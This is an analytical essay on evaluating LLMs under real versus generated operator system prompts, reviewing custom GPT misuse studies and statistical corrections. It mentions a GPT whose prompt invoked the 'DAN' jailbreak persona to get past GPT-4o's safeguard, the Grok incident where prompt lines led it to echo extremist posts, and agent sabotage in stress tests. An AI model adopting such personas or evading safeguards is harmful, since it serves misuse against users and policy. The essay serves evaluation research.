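The best evidence on rule-breaking operators comes from the custom GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own system prompt and sometimes added files and connections to other software. For *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the store for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. They used GPT-4o mini to score each one's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of forbidden uses such as fraud or malware. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 high-scoring GPTs. They counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed, which left 2,051.

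That is 0.27% of the GPTs they collected. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could not read the system prompts and so missed GPTs that hid their purpose. In a separate scan, they found 446 GPTs linked to websites that security services had flagged as malicious, and most of these GPTs posed as legitimate services. They also cite an earlier manual review of 1,000 GPTs that found eight misused ones, or 0.8%.

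With shares this low, a set of 200 generated prompts with no rule-breaking operators may be no worse than a random sample of real ones. If 0.27% of GPTs are misused, a random sample of 200 would include no misused GPTs 58% of the time. At 0.8%, it would include none 20% of the time. The omission matters to a platform that hosts thousands of operators, though it matters little to a single operator such as a furniture shop.

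Even for a platform, the share of prompts can be misleading, because a few products get most of the use. Misused GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total. One GPT, which rewrote machine-generated text to evade AI detectors, had about 300,000 of those conversations, so a test that left out its prompt would miss about 40% of the total.

Shen and colleagues also tested the 1,314 misused GPTs that offered opening questions. In conversations that used no tools, the GPTs answered 77% of the questions in the illegal-activity category and 46% in the hate-speech category. There are no matching figures for plain ChatGPT, so these rates don't show how much the operators' prompts contributed. In one direct comparison, a GPT answered a question about crossing borders illegally that GPT-4o's safeguard had blocked. The researchers extracted the GPT's system prompt, which told the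 model to act as "DAN", a well-known persona that supposedly can "do anything now".

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) compared custom GPTs with plain ChatGPT on a larger scale. They searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and tested 782 GPTs. GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead that GPT to break OpenAI's policies on romantic companionship, privacy or academic dishonesty. GPT-4o also judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a person's in 39 of 40 test cases.

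Overall, 58.7% of the GPTs were non-compliant, meaning that at least one of a GPT's five replies broke the policy. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The search words for cybersecurity included "code" and "coding", so many GPTs in that group were probably ordinary programming assistants.

The researchers then sent the same requests to GPT-4 in ChatGPT without customisation. They could rerun 688 of the 782 sets of requests, and in 93% of those 688, GPT-4 received the same verdict as the custom GPT. Only the custom GPT broke the policy in 34 sets, and only GPT-4 did in 14. The non-compliance rate was 55.5% for the custom GPTs and 52.6% for GPT-4, a small difference that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.006, own calculation). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the underlying model and that customisation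 tends to amplify them.

This comparison is reassuring for the evaluator because it tests the same user requests with real operator configurations and with no operator prompt. If the verdicts hardly differ, a generated prompt would probably have produced similar ones.

However, the scoring makes matching verdicts likely even when violation rates differ widely. Suppose plain ChatGPT breaks the companionship policy in 40% of its replies and a romantic GPT does so in 90%. With five requests each, ChatGPT would get a non-compliant verdict 92% of the time and the romantic GPT almost always, so their verdicts would usually match. The requests also directly invited violations, which leaves the operator's prompt less room to affect the result.

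Rodriguez and colleagues saw differences between romantic GPTs and plain ChatGPT that the verdicts couldn't capture. Several romantic GPTs adopted explicit romantic personas or inserted links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, and plain ChatGPT did neither. An LLM asked to write a companion app's system prompt might well include the persona, but it probably wouldn't add the advertising.

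### Whether generators soften what they write

A safety-trained model might refuse to write a system prompt for a product that breaks the model developer's rules, or write a tamer version. It might also write many prompts that all sound alike. There is little direct evidence of either tendency, and no published study appears to have asked models for permissive operator prompts and counted how many they refused or toned down.

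The closest evidence suggests that models will write objectionable test material, at least when the task presents the harm as something to test for. GPT-4o wrote the requests used by Rodriguez and colleagues, including one for steps to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without consent. In a check of 60 requests, it consistently produced the mix of direct and deceptive ones that the researchers had specified. The models that wrote PropensityBench's scenarios also wrote system prompts describing harmful tools. A refusal seems more likely if a model is asked to write in the voice of an operator who wants the harm.

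Softer wording can also raise a failure rate, because it removes the cue that would lead a cautious model to refuse. In the drug-market scenario of Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped refusing after the auditor toned down the system prompt to make it more realistic. Evaluators therefore can't assume that sanitised prompts make a model look safer than it is.

Real prompts can be repetitive too. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected the configurations of 10,000 popular GPT apps and found considerable plagiarism and duplication. They could easily obtain nearly 90% of the system prompts, so other builders could presumably copy them. In Shen and colleagues' data, one builder published 97 GPTs within four hours, all for evading AI detectors.

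Builders copy existing prompts, perhaps including their mistakes, while a generator repeats its own patterns. A generated set and a real one could therefore be equally repetitive but repeat different things, and a single measure of how similar the prompts in each set are would not reveal the difference.

Researchers also sanitise real prompts. Mu and colleagues built their test set from real prompts, but first removed obscene ones, partial duplicates and those in languages other than English. This was reasonable, since they needed prompts they could run and grade, but an evaluator who borrows a cleaned collection like this may find that it omits the same kinds of operators that her generated prompts omit.

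### Old rules and ordinary lines

Operators often edit their prompts after something goes wrong, and few have a reason to reread the whole text each time. This makes it likely that the rules in real prompts often contradict one another, but no count of contradictions is available. Real prompts also contain several guardrails on average, and experiments show that models break more rules as the number of rules grows.

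We know without testing that contradictory rules in a prompt cause failures. If one rule promises refunds within 30 days and another within 14, either granting or refusing a refund on day 20 breaks one of them. But we need an experiment to find out which rule each model follows, and whether it notices the conflict and asks for help. Models A and B could differ on this even if they follow consistent rules equally well.

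Generated prompts probably contain fewer contradictions than real ones because a model usually writes each one in a single pass. An evaluator could try to imitate an operator's successive edits by giving the generator a series of invented complaints and having it add a rule after each. This might produce long, untidy prompts, but a capable generator might also fix conflicts that an operator would have left in.

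The best-documented case of old instructions changing a product's behaviour is Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, it began posting antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to other code in the system began feeding the bot deprecated instructions late on 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

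To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, and it blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human, keep the post engaging and avoid repeating information. According to a copy of xAI's full statement on the website *groks instructies*, the update had added 11 instructions, and the underlying language model had not changed.

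The first of the three lines looks risky, but the other two would fit many marketing or community chatbots. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to match extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing. The failure therefore depended on the messages as well as the prompt, and an evaluator who tested the same lines with polite users might have found nothing wrong. A generator could easily write such lines too, but the evaluator's test would not pair them with extremist posts.

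The copied statement also says xAI's usual checks before a release include testing the bot's system prompt against the range of personas on X. But the old instructions reached users through a change to different code. Testing the prompt an operator has on file can miss this kind of failure if the product sends the model different instructions.

All of this comes from xAI's own account, which includes no failure rates with and without the three lines. Other changes may have contributed. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reported that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions the weekend before, telling it to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

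xAI isn't a typical operator either. It develops the model it deploys, and its bot answers in public threads where strangers can supply extremist material. A bank's support chat has neither feature. The case shows that a few lines can cause a serious failure in a real product, but it can't show how often ordinary operators' prompts contain such lines.

### Instructions that no longer fit the product

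An operator's prompt may tell the model to look up orders with a tool that has since changed, or to quote prices from a file that nobody has updated. Many real products use files or tools that can go out of date. Among the ordinary GPTs that Shen and colleagues collected, 23.8% had uploaded files and 2.6% had connections to outside services. Companies that build directly on a model's API probably use such connections more often. These figures don't measure how many prompts are actually outdated.

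Generated scenarios seldom contain accidental mismatches between the prompt and the tools, because the same process usually writes both, as in PropensityBench and Petri. A careful evaluator would normally treat such a mismatch as a defect and remove it.

Broken connections to outside services changed how misused GPTs responded. In the economic-harm category, the GPTs answered 92% of opening questions when they used ChatGPT's built-in tools but only 64% when they used outside services. Shen and colleagues read the records and attributed the low rate mainly to failed connections. One GPT, for example, reported that it could not reach a service called StealthGPT. Only 49 of the 4,579 conversations used outside services alone, so the exact rates are uncertain.

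The broken connections made these GPTs less harmful by preventing them from doing what their builders intended. The same fault in a shop's support chat could be harmful if the model invents an order status instead of reporting that the lookup failed. We therefore can't tell, just from knowing that real products contain broken tools, whether a generated test overstates or understates the failure rate.

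A tool can also work as designed and still return something the prompt's author didn't expect. According to an xAI statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. One search turned up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, the model looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said on the topic. xAI then changed the prompts. A simulated search tool would probably not have returned that meme, because the simulator would have needed information about a joke that had only just spread.

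### Other languages and specialist trades

About 15% of the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues found were not in English. Korean accounted for 6.3% of misused GPTs but only 2.1% of ordinary ones, and Korean builders seemed to favour tools in the fraud category. The researchers couldn't see the prompts, so they identified each GPT's language from its public description and opening questions. They also searched with English words, so they probably undercounted other languages.

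Current models will write Korean operator prompts when asked, so if an evaluator's set has none, the most likely reason is that her instructions didn't mention them. Two harder questions are whether Korean prompts written by a model resemble those written by Korean companies, and whether the language of an operator prompt changes how often models break its rules. The studies of custom GPTs don't answer either one.

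There is some evidence that an operator's rules in specialist trades can affect models in opposite ways. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 real cybersecurity incidents and used software to check whether the models' proposed actions complied with policy. Adding the policy text to the prompt improved compliance for GPT-5.2 and reduced it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on actions that require approval.

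If a generated prompt for a security assistant leaves out the approval policy, testing with that prompt could therefore favour the wrong model. The incidents were real, but the experiment compared prompts with and without the policy text, so it doesn't show how often generators omit such policies. A generator trained on few internal security manuals might instead write a vaguer rule, which could affect scores differently from either including the policy or omitting it.

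### Testing the whole application

Many of these failures arise from a combination of prompt, tools, data and users. One way to find them is to test the finished product instead of a model with an invented prompt. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested two public-facing chatbots this way before their release, sending messages to each and grading the replies without examining its internal components.

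Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic test messages about undesirable content, specialised advice and politics, then applied attack templates to them to produce another 33,600. The two chatbots responded notably differently, which the researchers attribute to the chatbots' configuration and context. The tests also revealed risks early enough for the development teams to address them before release.

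This supports the view that a bare model's scores can't substitute for a product's. But the account of the pilot gives no safety scores for either chatbot, so the size of the difference is unknown. It also doesn't separate the system prompt's effect from those of the other components, and the team didn't repeat the tests with generated prompts. Comparing whole applications provides weaker evidence about generated prompts than swapping them for the real ones in the same application would.

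Goh and colleagues also explain why a general safety grader can miss an operator's failures. A company may want its refund chatbot to decline any conversation about self-harm because of legal liability. If the chatbot gives a kind and medically sensible answer, a standard classifier will mark it safe even though the answer breaks the company's rule. The evaluator needs the operator's actual expectations to grade the reply, but a generated prompt contains only an LLM's prediction of them.

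Testing the finished product works well for a client that already has one, but it comes late for a client still choosing between models A and B. That client could build a version of its product on each and test both. An outside researcher who wants results for hundreds of operators usually can't access their products, except public ones like custom GPTs.

### When planted temptations overstate failure

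Generated prompts can also make failures look too common, by including temptations that real products seldom contain. Suppose the evaluator, worried about misuse, makes 20 of her 200 prompts (10%) come from operators who ask for forbidden conduct. If a model complies in 75% of conversations under those prompts, they add 7.5 percentage points to its failure rate. Even if the 75% is accurate, the overall failure rate can be far too high, because the same behaviour adds only 0.2 points if 0.27% of real operators ask for such conduct, and 0.6 points if 0.8% do.

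The overstatement grows quickly when a scenario combines several unusual conditions. PropensityBench combines a broken safe tool, a forbidden alternative and pressure to finish. Suppose that in a real office the safe tool fails in 2% of tasks, half of those tasks have a forbidden alternative, and 5% of the tasks with both involve similar pressure. All three conditions would then occur together in 0.05% of tasks, and a model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79% would take the harmful path in about four tasks in 10,000. A stress-test score can therefore be far above the rate in use, though these shares are invented and the model might also fail under less pressure.

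Sabotage nearly disappeared in the more realistic audits of Google's Gemini agents, which suggests that less realistic audits overstate misbehavior. That result concerns whole scenarios, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the operator prompt. The realistic scenarios may also have given the models fewer chances to misbehave.

Using real operator prompts doesn't prevent this error if researchers select them for a particular risk. Rodriguez and colleagues found a 58.7% non-compliance rate, but only among GPTs that matched their search words. The rate was 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs and 98% for romantic ones. They call their rates a lower bound because longer conversations might reveal more violations, which is reasonable for the share of these GPTs that someone could get to break a rule. But 58.7% is probably much too high as an estimate of how often ordinary users receive a forbidden reply,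 because GPT-4o wrote every request to test the policy and a single bad reply was enough for a GPT to fail.

The users in a test can be as unrepresentative as the operators. Goh and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a poor safety score may still be suitable for release if, for example, users have to log in, which discourages attacks. Their 33,600 attack messages test how the chatbots respond to people trying to break them, but can't be used to estimate how many such people a government service will attract.

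How often users send requests that could lead to a failure also depends on the product. Requests for romantic role-play may be almost absent from a furniture shop's support chat but could make up most of the traffic in a companion app. The same 20 prompts could therefore overstate the failure rate for one client and understate it for another.

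## How a small sample of real prompts can test and correct a synthetic score

Suppose the evaluator persuades 100 companies to let her run tests under their real operator prompts. A hundred prompts can't cover every kind of product, but she can use them to estimate how far off her synthetic score is and correct it. Statisticians have well-tested formulas for this, although nobody appears to have published results from applying them to operator prompts.

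### Pairing each real prompt with a twin

For each company, the evaluator writes a short description of the product from its public pages, such as "a support chat for an online furniture shop". A model that hasn't seen the real system prompt writes a synthetic one from this description. The evaluator then sends the same user requests under both prompts, keeping the tested model, tools and grading method the same. A reply counts as a violation if it breaks a rule in the system prompt it was generated under.

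Both prompts in a pair describe the same product and receive the same requests, so a consistent difference in scores must come from the prompt text. Comparing 100 real prompts with 100 unrelated synthetic ones would mix this effect with differences in which products the two sets cover. Some of the difference within a pair will still be due to chance, and running each real prompt twice would show how much its score varies by chance alone.

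Suppose model A breaks a rule in 9% of its replies under the real prompts and 6% under their twins, and in 6.5% under a much larger set of N synthetic prompts. The difference estimator corrects the large set's score with the n pairs:

corrected score = mean over the N synthetic prompts + mean of (real − twin) over the n pairs

Here that is 6.5% + 3 points, or 9.5%. This is slightly above the 9% from real prompts alone because the twins scored half a point lower than the large set. That suggests the 100 products were slightly easier than average, so the 9% was probably a little low too.

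This reasoning fails if the evaluator made the large set differently from the twins. Suppose she had used older instructions for the large set, and it scored 4%. The formula would give 7%, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the difference estimator is correct only if the average gap between true and predicted values is the same in both sets.

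The products with real prompts also have to come from the same population as those with only synthetic ones. The evaluator could list 5,000 deployed products, have a model write a prompt from each one's public description, and ask a random 100 of the companies for their real prompts. She can't substitute products that the model invented. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) similarly generate each synthetic text from one real text. They warn that treating text a model generates without a real source as extra data gives no statistical guarantee. Showing the model the 100 real prompts would bring its versions closer to them, but she couldn't do the same for the other 4,900 products, whose real prompts she doesn't have.

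### When the correction helps

The correction removes a systematic error but can add random error. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 (20 percentage points) between prompts, among both real prompts and twins. With 100 real prompts alone, the standard error of the average is 0.20 ÷ √100, or 0.020. If N is very large, the standard error of the corrected score is

0.20 × √(2 × (1 − r)) ÷ √100

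where r is the correlation between the scores of real prompts and their twins. It is high if the real prompts that cause the most violations have twins that also cause many.

| Correlation between twins | Real prompts alone | Difference estimator | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

If scores vary equally among the real prompts and their synthetic twins, the difference estimator improves precision only when the correlation between paired scores is above 0.5. Below that, the differences within pairs vary more than the real scores do, so the evaluator would get a more precise answer by using the real scores alone. The threshold is lower if scores vary less among the twins. For example, it is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 0.10 for the twins and 0.20 for the real prompts.

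The weighted correction avoids the loss by multiplying every synthetic score in the formula, including the twins' scores, by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator and a weight of 0 ignores the synthetic set. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, show that the best weight for an average is

λ = covariance of real and twin scores ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of synthetic scores)

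With equal spreads and a very large N, this is r. At a correlation of 0.3, the synthetic scores therefore count for less than a third as much as before, and the standard error falls to just under that of real prompts alone. But the evaluator has to estimate λ from her pairs, and with 20 pairs the estimate could be poor. The guarantee that weighting doesn't hurt applies only to large samples.

The size of the synthetic set also matters. With the original 200 generated prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the difference estimator has a standard error of 0.019, hardly better than using real prompts alone. With 2,000 generated prompts, the standard error falls to 0.013. Generating more than that makes almost no difference, because the remaining error comes from the 100 pairs.

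To compare models A and B, the evaluator should calculate the gap between their scores under each prompt, then correct the average gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison because models tend to struggle with the same questions, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.20 between prompts, she would need about 350 real prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap. The weighted correction would reduce this to about 125 if the gaps under real prompts and twins correlated at 0.8, but only to about 320 if they correlated at 0.3. The correlation may well be lower for gaps than for single scores, because subtraction removes the shared difficulty that twins probably reproduce best.

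No one appears to have measured these correlations for operator prompts, but a result from language models that imitate particular people is discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.20. If the correlation for operator prompts were the same, 100 pairs with the best weighting would give an estimate about as precise as one from 104 real prompts alone.

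Prompt twins may do better, because the same tested model answers the same requests under both prompts. But the study suggests that longer product descriptions might not help much, since the correlation was already 0.145 with only 14 demographic facts per person.

### Counting prompts instead of replies

If only 20 companies take part, the evaluator might send 100 requests under each prompt to compensate. But the 2,000 replies wouldn't be independent observations, because replies under the same prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. The intraclass correlation (ρ, introduced earlier) measures how similar replies under the same prompt are.

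With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard design-effect formula from survey sampling, which Kaur also used, divides the 2,000 replies by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, making them equivalent to about 183 independent replies. More requests under the same 20 prompts could never raise this above 200, far below the equivalent of about 1,050 from 2,000 replies spread over 200 prompts. If the violation rate is 10%, the evaluator who ignores the clustering would report a standard error of 0.7 percentage points instead of the correct figure of about 2.2.

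Miller found errors of this size in existing tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after he accounted for questions that shared a passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so evaluators have to measure the effect of clustering in their own data.

Rerunning the same request adds even less information. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a median intraclass correlation of about 0.75 for repeated runs of benchmark questions. At that correlation, five runs of one question give as much information as 1.25 independent observations.

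The evaluator can avoid this mistake by averaging the replies under each prompt into one score, then calculating the standard error from the 20 scores or pairs. She should also group prompts that companies copied from one another, since near-duplicates don't provide independent evidence about operators.

Sending more requests per prompt can still make the correction more useful, because random variation in the replies lowers the measured correlation between real prompts and their twins. Suppose true violation rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the true rates of real prompts and their twins correlate at 0.8. With ten requests per prompt, the measured correlation would be only about 0.56, not far above the break-even point, but with 100 it would be about 0.77.

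### Correcting a judge and correcting a prompt set

These formulas come from prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines a small set of measurements with a larger set of machine predictions. Model evaluators usually use it to correct the verdicts of a judge model. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 human preferences between answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o mini judge the same answers. They then used only a few of the human preferences to correct the judge. The weighted correction gave estimates as precise as 20% to 25% more human preferences would have given on their own.

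In that experiment, people had written all the questions, and the large set lacked only human verdicts. A generated operator prompt creates a different problem because the input itself is artificial. Even if a perfect judge graded every reply, the score would measure behaviour under prompts that no company uses.

Prediction-powered inference can correct the synthetic score if the evaluator treats the product as the input, its score under the real prompt as the true value, and its score under the generated prompt as the prediction. Each of the 100 pairs must therefore contain a real and a generated prompt for the same product, and the products in the large set must represent the same population as those in the pairs. The method doesn't correct for errors by the judge, so people should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts on replies under the real prompts.

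Robotics provides a closer example than judge correction. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested how well robots pick up toys and other objects. They made a 3D model of each real object from a photograph, so each real trial had a simulated twin, and then simulated hundreds of additional objects. With 60 pairs, the savings in real trials depended on how well the simulations predicted them:

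| Robot test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| One robot program, many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Second program, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Second program, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

In the last test, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small remaining differences. A refusal test with blatantly harmful requests could have the same problem, because almost every operator prompt would give nearly the same score.

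The robot experiment also shows how hard it is to use the same procedure throughout. The additional objects came from a library of existing and computer-generated 3D models instead of photographs of real objects. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike the real ones, but the correction is valid only if the remaining objects gave the same average simulated score as twins made from photographs would have.

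### What no correction repairs

An unrepresentative sample of real prompts can bias the corrected score and still give it a narrow confidence interval. Boyeau and colleagues showed this with image classifiers by oversampling images that resembled one category. Their 90% confidence intervals should have contained the true accuracy nine times in ten, but did so only 50% of the time with 50 labelled images and 16% with 500. More data made the problem worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. When the images were reweighted to match the full population, the intervals contained the true accuracy between 91% and 94% of the time.

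An evaluator can reweight operator prompts in the same way if she knows why some kinds are overrepresented. For example, she can give less weight to hobby projects if their builders are unusually willing to share. But companies may decline to share prompts because they are messy or produce embarrassing replies, and product descriptions may not reveal which prompts have these problems.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) simulates a similar problem in consumer surveys, where people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given. Even a correction that combined reweighting with model predictions left a large bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. The paper recommends correcting a synthetic survey only when there is a complete list of the people invited and a record of who responded. The evaluator should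 likewise invite companies at random from a list and report how many declined. More companies might agree if they could run the test themselves and send back only the scores.

A corrected average can also be wrong for a particular group. Tigre and Souto cite a survey experiment in which a correction for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5%. A three-point correction based on 100 varied companies could likewise make the estimate less accurate for furniture shops. The client would need enough pairs from similar products, or a test under its own prompt.

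The 100 real prompts can reveal failures that the generator's prompts never trigger, but only if they include the kind of prompt that causes those failures. If 5% of operators write contradictory rules, a random sample will almost certainly include some of their prompts, and the effect will show up in the corrected average. If a type of prompt makes up only 1% of the population, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none, and generating more synthetic prompts doesn't reduce that chance.

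Rare failures are even harder to correct for. If one operator prompt in 1,000 causes a serious privacy violation, a random sample of 100 will contain no such prompt about 90% of the time. If every real prompt and twin then scores zero, the estimated standard error will also be zero, making the estimate look perfectly precise. By the rule of three, the evaluator can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of operator prompts cause the failure often enough for her requests to reveal it.
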